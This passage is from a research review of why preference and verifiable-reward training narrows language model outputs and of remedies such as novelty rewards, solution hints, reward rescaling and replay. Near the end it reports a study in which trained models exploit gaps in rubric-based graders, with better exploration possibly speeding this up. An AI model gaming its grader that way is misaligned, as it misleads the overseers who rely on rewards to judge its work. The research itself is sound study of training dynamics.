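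| Task and model | Similarity, SFT | Similarity, RLHF | Similarity, with novelty reward | Quality, RLHF | Quality, with novelty reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Gemma-2B | 0.538 | 0.702 | 0.672 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Summaries, Gemma-7B | 0.544 | 0.760 | 0.748 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Instructions, Gemma-2B | 0.677 | 0.767 | 0.731 | −1.01 | −0.90 |
| Instructions, Gemma-7B | 0.638 | 0.730 | 0.686 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

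Across all four models, the novelty reward undid 6–18% of the rise in similarity that RLHF caused on summaries, and 17–48% on instructions. Its effect on wording was larger, with 9–40% more distinct word sequences than under ordinary RLHF. Quality hardly suffered. The reward model's scores changed by −0.03 to +0.16, and scores on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark graded by GPT-4, rose by 0.1 to 0.5 points. This is the best evidence among these studies that a bonus can make the outputs of preference-trained models more varied, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these outputs are generally still less varied than the SFT model's.

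It is harder to say that exploration caused the improvement, because the novelty reward changes the training objective as well as what the policy samples. The policy may vary its wording only because variety is rewarded. A cleaner test would remove the novelty reward late in training and check whether the variety lasts. If it did, the policy would have found good alternatives that the ordinary reward also supports. If the answers converged again, the ordinary objective or the raters' preferences would be the more likely cause of the collapse.

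Sun and colleagues also tried two simpler changes on Gemma-2B. Raising the policy's sampling temperature during training, which adds exploration without changing the reward, made its answers moderately more varied. A stronger KL penalty increased variety more but somewhat reduced quality. In Kirk and colleagues' summarisation study, however, a stronger penalty reduced variety, so its effect seems to depend on the setup.

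### Bonuses on hard problems

The argument for these bonuses is strongest for hard prompts, where good responses are rare. Xie and colleagues motivate XPO by noting that a model is unlikely to produce a novel and correct proof by chance, and Chen, Chen and colleagues mention questions with a unique correct solution. But both groups, like Sun and colleagues, tested their methods mainly on ordinary chat prompts and summaries, and reported averages over all prompts. If the bonus helped only on the few hard prompts, those averages would show little of the improvement.

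Li and colleagues came closest to isolating hard prompts. They started with 17,000 mathematics problems and removed about 5,000 that their starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts. They trained on the rest with DPO, using pairs of one correct and one wrong response. A program checked the answers, so this is preference-style training without human preferences. The table shows pass@16 on three test sets.

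| Test set | DPO | DPO with GEB, three versions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.8% | 92.8–93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6–65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2–29.5% |
| Average | 56.9% | 61.9–62.8% |

All three versions achieved an average gain of five to six points, which is larger than any of the gains in GEB's chat win rates. But many of the problems left after filtering were probably only moderately hard, since a model that solves a problem 30% of the time fails twice in a row 49% of the time. Each training pair also needed a correct response, so problems that the model never solved could not contribute. Without pass@1 figures, we can't tell whether the gain came from more varied attempts or more accurate ones.

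Li and colleagues also didn't run the same comparison on the 5,000 easier problems. If the bonus had helped as much there, the gain would have little to do with rare answers. In preference training itself, researchers could sort prompts by difficulty, as in the proposed test of the rhyming-poetry conjecture. They could then train with and without the bonus under the same reward model and compare quality and variety at each difficulty level.

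## Guided exploration on problems the model cannot solve

The exploration bonuses in the previous section still relied on the model finding correct responses itself. Qu and colleagues studied problems where it almost never does. They compared the usual ways of adding exploration with privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), which gives the model part of a correct solution during training. Their comparison is the most direct test of the exploration explanation on hard prompts, but it used RLVR rather than preference training.

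### Problems with almost no correct rollouts

Qu and colleagues call a problem hard if the starting model's pass@k is about zero even for large k. Their starting model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already fine-tuned. On a standard set of 17,000 mathematics problems, it produced at least one correct rollout in 32 attempts for fewer than half of the problems. The rest give no update, and many training pipelines discard them.

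For the main experiments, the team kept a problem only if the model failed it in 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. The high token limit matters because a model can run out of tokens on a problem it knows how to solve. Training usually fixes such failures without special exploration, since the model learns to shorten its reasoning.

Even this filter lets through some problems the model can solve. A problem that the model solves once in 200 attempts on average has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts. When the team tested the starting model again on the hard set, its pass@1 was 0.57% and its pass@16 was 7.4%.

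### Why the usual remedies failed

The first remedy combined a KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens. The model solved about the same share of hard problems at least once in eight attempts as it did with ordinary training. Token entropy rose out of control early in the run and never came back down. There were few correct answers to reinforce, so probably little counteracted the bonus.

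The team then loosened the clipping range. GRPO normally limits how much a single update can raise a token's probability, and a higher limit should let the model learn more from a rare success. The model solved no more problems, and its entropy rose again. Qu and colleagues argue that one or two gradient steps can't teach the model a whole unfamiliar solution and mostly raise the probability of tokens such as "Wait" and "maybe". Almost anything can follow these tokens, and the update also makes the model less sure of its usual choices. Later rollouts are then more random, which strengthens the effect.

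A third remedy was to train on pass@k directly, so that the model needs only one success among k attempts. If c of n rollouts are correct, the rewards are

correct rollout: k/n

wrong rollout: (k/n) · ρ

where ρ is the probability that k − 1 of the other rollouts, drawn at random, include a correct one. Wrong rollouts earn something because they belong to groups that succeed. If one rollout in eight is correct and k is 4, each wrong rollout earns 43% as much as the correct one. If k is 8, they all earn the same, and the model has no reason to prefer the correct answer. If none is correct, they all earn zero, as in ordinary training. In the experiments, raising k lowered both the average reward and the number of hard problems solved.

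Prakash and Buvanesh saw a related failure in their graph-search task. When nearly every attempt failed, their diversity objective produced very large updates against wrong answers, and the model began repeating the same characters. The same objective worked on an easier version of the task that the model could already solve about 20% of the time.

### Easier problems and ray interference

The fourth remedy mixed in easier problems so that the model might learn skills it could reuse. Qu and colleagues added 256 problems that the starting model solved about 30% of the time. Progress on the hard set was faster at first but soon levelled off. Pass@16 ended at 23.8%, compared with 32.9% after training on the hard problems alone.

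They attribute this to ray interference, a term from earlier work on reinforcement learning by Schaul and colleagues. The model improves fastest on problems where it already earns reward, and because all problems share the same weights, those improvements can slow progress on the others. In the simple policy with one score per answer, the expected gradient on the correct answer's score is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This is 0.21 for a problem the model solves 30% of the time and 0.001 for one it solves once in 1,000 attempts, so the expected gradient is about 210 times as large for the easier problem.

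To isolate the effect, the team trained on two problems, one easy and one hard. When the model trained on the hard problem alone, it typically got no reward until it happened to succeed, then learned quickly. Adding an easy problem on an unrelated subject made it learn the hard one much more slowly. An equally easy but closely related problem interfered less, though the paper is inconsistent about whether it helped slightly or still slowed learning. Replacing the easy problem with a hinted version of the hard one was the only change that clearly sped up learning.

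An earlier version of *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration* tracked an ordinary training run on a broader set of problems. The share of problems the model failed in all 16 attempts fell at first, then rose again. After step 150, these failures included some problems the starting model could solve. Over the same period, the share of problems the model solved every time kept growing.

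Interference does not always occur, though. The easier examples that worked in Prakash and Buvanesh's task were closely matched to the hard ones. The model must find which branch of a star-shaped graph leads to a target. The hard graphs have ten branches of ten nodes each, and the easier ones have five branches of five nodes. A model trained only on the smaller graphs reached about 65% on the hard ones.

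Other easy graphs did not work. On graphs with two branches of five nodes, the model learned to check two branches and then answer, and on graphs with five branches of two nodes, it learned a simple lookup. So easier problems can help if they require the skill the hard problem needs. Qu and colleagues had instead chosen their easier problems by success rate.

### Starting from part of a solution

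POPE takes a correct solution to each hard problem, written by a person or another model, and finds a short opening from which the starting model succeeds at least once. If no opening works, it uses a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. The model then trains on two versions of the problem in equal numbers, one with the opening and an instruction to build on it, and one with neither. It never trains to imitate the opening. The model generates every rollout, and only correct final answers earn reward.

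The table lists pass@1, then pass@16. AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 are sets of competition problems that the model did not train on, and HMMT is the harder of the two.

| Training problems | Hard set | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% / 7.4% | 48.1% / 77.3% | 29.1% / 53.0% |
| Hard | 13.6% / 32.9% | 49.6% / 81.4% | 31.0% / 63.8% |
| Hard, with POPE | 15.5% / 42.5% | 53.1% / 82.6% | 37.8% / 67.5% |
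| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% / 23.8% | 57.2% / 82.5% | 37.2% / 62.8% |
| Hard and 256 easy, with POPE | 14.3% / 38.9% | 58.8% / 83.9% | 38.1% / 67.2% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% / 25.1% | 61.9% / 83.8% | 37.0% / 60.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with POPE | 14.0% / 36.4% | 62.0% / 84.3% | 40.5% / 70.4% |

On the hard set alone, ordinary training raised pass@16 by about 25 points without hints, and POPE raised it by almost ten points more. Rare successes were therefore enough to start learning on many of these problems, and the hints extended it to more. The hints made a larger difference when the training set also included 1,000 easy problems. Pass@1 on the hard set was then 14.0% with hints and 2.2% without.

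The scores of 58% and 83% in the paper's introduction are for AIME 2025 and come from the mixture with 256 easy problems. Most of that improvement came from the easy problems, since the same mixture without hints reached 57.2% and 82.5%. The HMMT results are better evidence for POPE. With 1,000 easy problems in the mixture, the hints raised pass@16 on HMMT from 60.1% to 70.4%.

The hard-set scores are for problems in the training set, so they could partly reflect memorised answers. The HMMT results make this less of a concern, and the paper's earlier version also reported gains on hard problems held out of training.

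Qu and colleagues think practice with a hint helps the model solve problems without one because the hint takes it to a point from which it can learn to finish. Reasoning models often restate or revisit earlier steps, so the successful rollouts also teach the model about points closer to the start. An unhinted attempt then only has to get near one of those points. To test this, the team told the model to continue without repeating or paraphrasing the hint. It then solved more problems with the hint and fewer without it, as their explanation predicts.

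The length of the hint also matters. In the earlier version's experiments, giving the model the first quarter of every solution worked worse than giving it the shortest useful opening, and reduced the number of unsolved problems no faster than ordinary training. A long hint can make a hard problem easy without teaching the model how to begin.

Imitating the same solutions in full did much worse. After SFT on them, pass@1 was 2.0% on the hard set and fell from 48.1% to 33.9% on AIME 2025. Qu and colleagues blame the difference in style between short written solutions and the model's own long reasoning. SFT on the openings followed by the model's own successful completions reduced the harm, but the model still scored 24.5% at pass@16 on the hard set, below ordinary reinforcement learning. In the curriculum study described earlier, however, SFT on a teacher's solutions did let models solve problems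 they couldn't solve before.

### Hints without a written solution

*P2O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for better prompts instead. It uses a looser definition of hard, which includes any problem the model solves at most once in six rollouts. After each pass through the training data, a language model reviews failed attempts and writes general instructions that might help. The method keeps the instructions that improve results on a separate group of hard problems. In the next pass, the model answers hard problems with these instructions, but the update makes its successful responses more likely under the original prompt, so the model doesn't need the instructions after training.

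In one example, the task is to find the radius of the smallest sphere that can hold four spheres of radius 1. The model placed three in a triangle with the fourth on top, which is the right arrangement, but gave a radius of 1 + √2, the value for four spheres in a flat square. When the improved prompt included a fact about distances in a regular tetrahedron, the model found the correct radius, 1 + √6/2. A prompt like this supplies missing knowledge as well as encouraging the model to try something different.

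P2O raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 54.8% to 63.0% when the model was trained on 5,000 problems from the DeepMath collection. Doubling the rollouts from six to 12 without the prompts gave 54.7%. On a second collection, P2O reached 64.7%, compared with 60.5% for ordinary training with six rollouts and 57.0% with 12. More rollouts are unlikely to lower accuracy by themselves, so the drop from 60.5% to 57.0% suggests that separate runs can differ by several points.

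It is less clear how many unsolvable problems the prompts made solvable. Lu and colleagues retested 1,980 problems that had counted as hard during the first pass. By then the model solved them 47.7% of the time without help, and the new prompts raised this to 53.0%. The model failed 559 of the problems in all six attempts without the prompts, then solved 202 of those at least once in six attempts with them. It would probably have solved some of the 202 in another six attempts without the prompts, so that number overestimates how many the prompts made solvable.

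As with POPE, the help that let the model solve the most problems was not the best for training. The starting model solved more of the held-out hard problems with prompts written by Kimi-K2, a much stronger model, than with prompts it wrote for itself (24.4% against 16.2% on average). Yet after training with Kimi-K2's prompts it scored 57.9% on the benchmarks, compared with 64.2% after training with its own. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from reasoning close to its own.

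A model's mistakes are another source of information. Tang and colleagues improved an 8-billion-parameter model's results by listing its earlier wrong answers in the prompt. The gains were smaller with a 4-billion-parameter version, at 3.2 points in pass@1 and 4.9 in pass@k over simply making more attempts. Part of the benefit came from a separate instruction to be concise, which the method adds when attempts reach the length limit. Removing the wrong answers but keeping that instruction lowered the larger model's pass@1 by 4.5 points.

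Ruling out a common wrong answer can help by making the correct one more likely. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one 1% of the time. If the prompt makes it avoid the wrong answer and the other probabilities keep their proportions, the probability of the correct answer rises to 5%, and the chance of getting it at least once in eight rollouts rises from 8% to 34%. Nam and colleagues found that including wrong answers in a conversation can make models repeat them, so it probably matters that Tang and colleagues' prompt presents them as mistakes to avoid. The method needs answers short enough to list, so it suits mathematics better than essays or long programs.

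Information can also come through the reward. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) uses a correct solution to identify intermediate results, then rewards each part of a rollout for reaching new ones. A rollout that reaches the final answer by any route gets full credit, so the model doesn't have to copy the reference solution. If a problem has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, rewarding only the final answer makes the update's signal-to-noise ratio shrink roughly as p^(n/2). For 20 steps at 50% each, that is about one in 1,000. On extremely hard mathematics problems, final-answer rewards produced no progress, while rewards for intermediate results raised both the success rate and pass@k when the model had more tokens.

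Two other methods for rewarding intermediate steps failed in Prakash and Buvanesh's task. Both methods estimate the value of a step by how often rollouts from that point succeed, which gives no information if none do. When the researchers used a stronger model to generate the rollouts, more than half of the steps received a signal, but the model being trained still didn't learn. A reward for partial progress therefore has to reflect what the model itself can do next.

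### Random variation and informed search

Hints can succeed where added randomness fails. Suppose a solution needs three unusual steps, and the model has a 5% chance of taking each one. It then succeeds once in 8,000 attempts. Adding enough randomness to double the probability of each step raises the success rate to once in 1,000, but will also cause errors in some routine steps. A hint that supplies the first two steps raises it to once in 20.

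The main lesson of the experiments above is that more rollouts, higher entropy and objectives that reward diversity seldom find an answer the model almost never samples, but information about where the answer lies, or where it doesn't, makes success common enough to reinforce. The same seems to hold in robotics. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) refined the instructions given to a robot's control model, which let the robot learn tasks at which it initially never succeeded. These included some where random changes to its actions had failed within the training budget.

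When a model does succeed occasionally, a better choice of variation can help even without a hint. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, look for responses that differ in the model's internal states. They average the final-layer activations over each response to get a vector h, then score its novelty as

novelty(h) = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

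The sum runs over the vectors of responses already chosen, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive constant. The score is high when h points in a direction that the earlier responses hardly cover. For example, if λ is 1, a vector of length 1 scores 1 in a new direction but only 0.1 in a direction that nine identical vectors already cover.

The team first used this score to pick responses from a large pool already sampled from the model. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this more than halved the number of responses they had to check to find a correct one on four of five tasks. The gains were largest on the hardest questions, where Microsoft's Phi-4 needed about a third as many checks on an arithmetic puzzle. But selection can't find an answer that isn't in the pool. It also gave worse results with some weaker models, and it didn't help when the pool came from high-temperature sampling,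 perhaps because incoherent responses look novel too.

They then added the novelty score to the reward during RLVR. On AIME 2024, the trained model did as well with 80 attempts as an ordinary GRPO model with 256. On two easier benchmarks, it needed 5.6 and 13.4 times fewer attempts to match GRPO's results with 256. It also matched or beat the starting model when both were given many attempts, while ordinary GRPO fell behind. This is good evidence that informed variation can prevent some of the narrowing, but the team did not separately test the method on problems with no initial successes.

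*SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) also compared random and directed exploration. It changed the reference distribution in the KL penalty to favour random tokens, rare tokens, or continuations at points where the model was unsure how to proceed. With GRPO, the third option gave the best average results on three mathematics benchmarks. None of the options uses a correct solution, so the model's uncertainty seems to contain some information about where to search.

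### Tasks without a checker

These results support part of the exploration explanation for preference training. A model can be capable of better answers that it almost never starts, and a temporary hint can lead it to produce them later without help. The methods are harder to transfer because each relies on a checker to recognise success.

Without a checker, a hint has to lead the model to an answer that the reward model scores above the familiar one, or training will remove the new answer. RLHF doesn't stall when every answer in a group is bad, so a hint would be useful only for changing which answers the model compares.

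A correct opening is also harder to define for a poem or a piece of advice. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) points out that success on open-ended tasks is often ambiguous, and that a response may meet some parts of a request but not others. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) tries to get around this with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. It uses them to guide the model's attempts and as the basis for the reward. The intended uses include medical consultation and creative writing.

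However, rubrics are weaker than a checker. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models against one grader and tested them with three others. A stronger training grader reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. When the rubric left out important kinds of failure, graders using it preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. Better exploration could make this worse by helping a model find the gaps in a rubric sooner. Tuyls and colleagues leave open how to explore without a checker while avoiding such exploitation.

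For open-ended prompts, the aim is often to keep several good kinds of answer, but POPE uses one reference solution per problem, and its pass@k scores don't count how many different solutions the model can find. A single hint could replace one dominant approach with another. In P2O, using different prompts within each group of rollouts gave 65.2% average accuracy, compared with 64.2% for one shared prompt, which is weak evidence that varied hints are better. A study of preference training would need to give hints towards several kinds of good answer and measure how many of them the model still produces once the hints are removed.

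## Training objectives that concentrate on one answer

In Li and colleagues' bandit experiment, the policy ended up on a single option even with an exploration bonus, because maximising average reward provides no incentive to keep a second answer. The KL penalty adds some incentive, but often too little. Training can also narrow the choice among answers that earn exactly the same reward, which needs a different explanation.

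### The best policy under a KL penalty

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over responses:

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β), then dividing by a constant Z so that the results add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β log Z. Putting this into the sum turns the objective into

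β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) therefore treat RLHF as an attempt to match a target distribution in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The derivation involves no sampling, so π* is optimal even for a learner that knows the reward of every possible response. If π* is concentrated, better exploration can only bring the policy there sooner.

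The constant Z cancels when we compare two responses:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) · exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β )

A reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 7 at β = 0.05, the coefficient in Kirk and colleagues' summarisation study, and by about 22,000 at β = 0.01. At 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the factor has 44 digits. If the rewards are equal, the factor is 1 and the reference model's odds stay as they were, whatever β is. (β only means something relative to the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect on π* as halving β.)

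The table uses the earlier example, in which the model compares time to a river, a thief or something fresh, with rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 1.0 respectively. The last column is the effective number of modes, exp(H).

| Policy | River | Thief | Fresh | Effective modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.4 |
| Target at β = 0.1 | 91% | 3.7% | 5.5% | 1.4 |
| Target at β = 0.05 | 23% | 0.3% | 77% | 1.8 |
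| Target at β = 0.01 | ~0% | ~0% | ~100% | 1.0 |

At β = 0.01, the model collapses completely onto the best answer, even with perfect exploration. At β = 0.1, the fresh metaphor becomes 55 times as common as before, but the river metaphor is still more common despite its much lower reward. The two are equally likely at about β = 0.059.

A stronger penalty doesn't always increase variety. In this example, the effective number of modes falls as β rises from 0.05 to 0.1, because the reference model is itself narrow. Kirk and colleagues also found that a stronger penalty reduced variety, but their reference model was more varied than the RLHF model, so this effect explains their result only in part, if at all.

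GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a simulation with two high-reward regions. One had a reward of 1.0, and the other had a reward of 0.75 but more probability under the reference model. The formula predicted a switch from the 0.75 region to the 1.0 region at β = 0.132, and in the simulation the switch happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same solution but concludes the opposite, that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the two papers differ on what counts as collapse. It argues that π* gives a probability above zero to every answer the reference model can produce. That is true, but an answer at odds of 1 to 22,000 also has a probability above zero, and hardly any user will ever see it.

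In a comment on the 2022 post about mode collapse, Paul Christiano argued more generally that a reward for single responses doesn't depend on how often the model gives each one. A rater comparing two metaphors can't know that the model gave one of them to the last hundred users. The average reward is Σ π(y) r(y), where π(y) is the probability of response y and r(y) is its reward, so it can't exceed the reward of the best response. Without a penalty, giving the best response every time is therefore optimal, and if two responses tie for best, every split between them is equally good. Rewarding variety requires a score that depends on what else the model tends to produce, as the novelty reward in Sun and colleagues' experiments did.

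### Preference collapse

In RLHF, the reward gaps come from disagreements between raters. The standard reward model assumes that the odds of a rater preferring a to b are exp(r(a) − r(b)), so the target can be written as

target odds = reference odds × (preference odds)^(1/β)

If 51% of raters prefer one drink suggestion to another, and the reference model gives both equally often, the target gives the more popular suggestion 51% of the time at β = 1, about 60% at β = 0.1, and about 98% at β = 0.01. With a 70% majority, the target gives the more popular suggestion 99.98% of the time at β = 0.1.

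*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse", where the model practically ignores a minority's preference. According to the paper, this occurs even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, so better preference data would not prevent it. Replacing the KL penalty with other divergences of the same general family doesn't remove the bias. Stopping training early limits the effect, but the policy is still moving towards a skewed target.

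Setting β to 1 is not enough, because the trained model still inherits the reference model's bias. If 70% of raters prefer apples to oranges and the reference model already picks apples 80% of the time, the optimal policy picks them about 90% of the time. Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r), so its odds of producing one response rather than another match the odds that raters prefer it. For real language models, they apply this only to responses that resemble natural language.

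They measured the divergence between the trained model and the preferences implied by the reward model. For Llama-2-7B, it was 2.23 after standard RLHF and 1.57 with their method. For the smaller OPT-1.3B, it was 1.16 after standard RLHF and 0.68 with their method. More than half of the divergence therefore remained in both cases.

It's also unclear how often anyone wants a model to match raters' preferences. Matching suits drink suggestions and contested opinions. But if 90% of raters recognise the correct answer to a factual question, a matched model that chooses between the two answers gives the wrong one 10% of the time. The error rate can be much higher when there are many poor responses. If one good response competes with 1,000 poor ones, each 5 points lower in reward, raters would pick the good response over any one of them 99.3% of the time, yet a policy proportional to exp(r) would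 produce it only 13% of the time. A small β fixes this by magnifying differences in reward, but it also magnifies every other small preference, including any that raters have for familiar answers.

### Equal rewards and a rescaled reward

In RLVR, every correct answer usually earns a reward of 1, so by the formula, a correct solution that was 900 times as common as another under the reference model is still 900 times as common in the target. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a second way the objective specifies collapse, because they call a target multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability. A target doesn't meet that definition if the reference model was lopsided.

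But a target that keeps the reference model's proportions among correct answers can't explain why those proportions change. If training reached this target exactly, wrong answers would become rarer and the variety among correct answers would stay the same. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that this variety fell in 14 of 15 comparisons.

In their simplest language model experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several seeds and KL coefficients, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which was more probable under the base model. Because the rewards were equal, the target odds of 1 versus 2 were the same in every run, so any run that settled on 2 can't have reached its target. Something about the path of training must have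 determined which number a run settled on.

Another explanation for mode collapse is the direction of the KL divergence. The divergence from policy to target, KL(π ‖ π*), is called the reverse KL. Textbooks describe it as "mode-seeking" because a simple model fitted this way tends to cover one peak and ignore the others. The forward KL swaps the two distributions, and a simple model fitted with it tends to cover all the peaks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, attribute the narrowing in RLVR to the reverse KL, and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also argues that researchers have neglected the alternatives. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the textbook intuition applies to models too simple to fit the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to fit several peaks with either divergence. They found that a forward KL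 penalty can also produce a target with only one peak.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* adds a loss that pulls the policy's relative preferences within each group of rollouts towards shares proportional to exp(r/α), where α is a fixed constant. On optimisation puzzles such as route planning, this raised average solution quality, measured by closeness to the best known solutions, from 40.1% to 43.9% when the puzzles were in text and from 38.4% to 43.1% when they were in images. These gains are evidence of a more effective search, but they give little indication of how many different solutions the trained model keeps.

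GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy, MARA, changes the rewards so that the target becomes flat across good answers. It first picks an anchor z, the response in the batch that is most probable under the reference model among those above a quality threshold. Every response above the threshold then gets the reward

r̄(y) = r(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

The second part is a bonus for being rare under the reference model. Substituting r̄ into the formula for π* cancels π_ref(y), so all the good responses are equally likely. With the river as anchor and β = 0.1, the bonus for the fresh metaphor is 0.68. But MARA discards reward differences above the threshold, so a superb metaphor and an adequate one get the same target probability. It also treats each wording as a separate response, so an idea with many possible wordings gets more total probability. Only responses the policy has sampled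 can receive the bonus.

On the 1-or-2 task, MARA kept rewards high, and many runs gave the two numbers about equally often. The chat results are less clear. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model on real user prompts and compared MARA, using each version of the penalty, to two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO.

| Model | Reward from a second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Embedding diversity |
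|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct kinds. Ordinary training had barely reduced that number, so there was little collapse to reverse, and only the forward version of MARA shows a gain clearly larger than the standard error. Neither version recovered the lost embedding diversity. In a third test, on models that design drug molecules, MARA found 4–12% more unique high-scoring molecules on average with the same number of evaluations, while broader measures of structural variety stayed about the same.

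### How one correct answer pulls ahead

The missing part of the explanation is how the policy moves during training. Take the simple policy with one score per answer and no penalty, and let each score follow the exact gradient of the average reward J. The score of answer i then changes at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − J), where pᵢ is the answer's probability. If two answers are both correct, with a reward of 1, subtracting one rate from the other gives

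d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = (1 − J)(p₁ − p₂)

While the model still makes mistakes, J is below 1, and the more common answer increases its lead. As in the metaphor example, this happens because the exact gradient weights each answer by its probability, so the common answer receives more reinforcement for the same reward. Neither the reward nor a lack of samples causes the growing lead.

To work out the size of the effect in a small case, suppose a model gives one correct answer 6% of the time, a second correct answer 4% of the time, and a single wrong answer the other 90% of the time.

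| Accuracy | Leader's share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 60% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

A correct answer with a modest lead ends up with nearly all the probability, even though any split between the two correct answers would earn the same reward. The narrowing slows as accuracy approaches 100%, because 1 − J shrinks.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version of this equation, in which rewards can differ:

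d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = p₁(r₁ − J) − p₂(r₂ − J)

They conclude that collapse is inevitable whenever a policy of this kind maximises expected reward, whatever the exploration strategy, and that too little exploration is therefore an incomplete explanation. They also describe a point of no return, after which the early leader must win, but this claim is too strong when rewards differ. A leader with a lower reward loses its advantage as it comes to dominate, because J approaches the leader's own reward, and the bandit theory described earlier proves that such policies eventually settle on the best action. The equation also needs to be modified for training with a KL penalty, because the solution then keeps the reference model's odds between equally rewarded answers. In practice a weak penalty may make little difference, as in the 1-or-2 task.

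Their correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by its probability. Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts give one correct answer and four give another. The algorithm estimates the probabilities as 0.75 and 0.25, so rewards of 1 become 1.33 and 4. The group average is 2, so training makes the common answer less likely and the rare one more likely. When the split is eight to eight, both rewards equal the average and training no longer favors either answer. In theory, the policy converges to giving each answer a probability proportional to its original reward.

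Sinha and colleagues tested this on a grid with several equally good corners. In two dimensions, GRPO put most of its probability on one corner, and so did FlowRL, a method designed to match a reward-based distribution. GRPO with the correction covered all the corners, and its distance from the ideal distribution was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for the other two. All three used an entropy bonus and the same number of samples, so the difference came from how training credited the samples. In four dimensions, the correction reduced the distance by only 29%.

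With graded rewards, the correction trains the model to give an answer half as good as the best one half as often, which is a poor aim if mediocre answers are plentiful. It also requires a way to tell when two rollouts contain the same answer, which is easy for grid positions but hard for essays. Like MARA, it can't reward an answer that no rollout contains.

It is uncertain how far the equation above applies to real language models, because their answers share weights instead of having one score each. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) models training with a replicator-type equation from population genetics. It predicts how a behaviour spreads, using how common the behaviour is after SFT and how far its reward exceeds that of the alternatives. The report's matching equation for reward, with one constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.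 In the standard replicator equation, two variants with equal fitness keep their proportions, whereas in the equation above the more common one gains. Chance would still matter, because each update uses a finite number of rollouts. One of two equal answers can disappear through random drift, as neutral gene variants do in small populations. That could also explain why the 1-or-2 runs did not all settle on the same number.

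Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It focuses mainly on misaligned traits, but a stock metaphor or a frequently used solution method could also count as a trait. The framework might therefore help to show how much an answer dominates because it earns more reward, and how much because it was already more likely before training.

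### Replaying solutions the model has already found

d'Aliberti and colleagues extended the winner-takes-all analysis to solutions that a program can identify. Their remedy, Re:Max, stores the first verified example of each solution that the model finds for a training problem. It then adds a second loss, which trains the model to reproduce the stored examples with equal weight. A solution that the model found once gets as much practice as one it found a thousand times.

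The team trained three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on the five ModeBench domains, with 16 rollouts per problem. Replay added an extra update on at most 16 stored examples but no rollouts. It raised pass@8 and the variety of correct answers at all three sizes, on test problems for which the model had no stored solutions. Adding the same replay loss to Dr. GRPO, a different RLVR algorithm, also improved both. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) likewise reports that its replay method generally gave more varied correct answers than GRPO at two model sizes.

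These results count against the simplest exploration explanation, in which training fails because the model never produces the alternative solutions. Every stored solution came from the model's own rollouts, so the model had produced the alternatives but lost them when it trained without replay.

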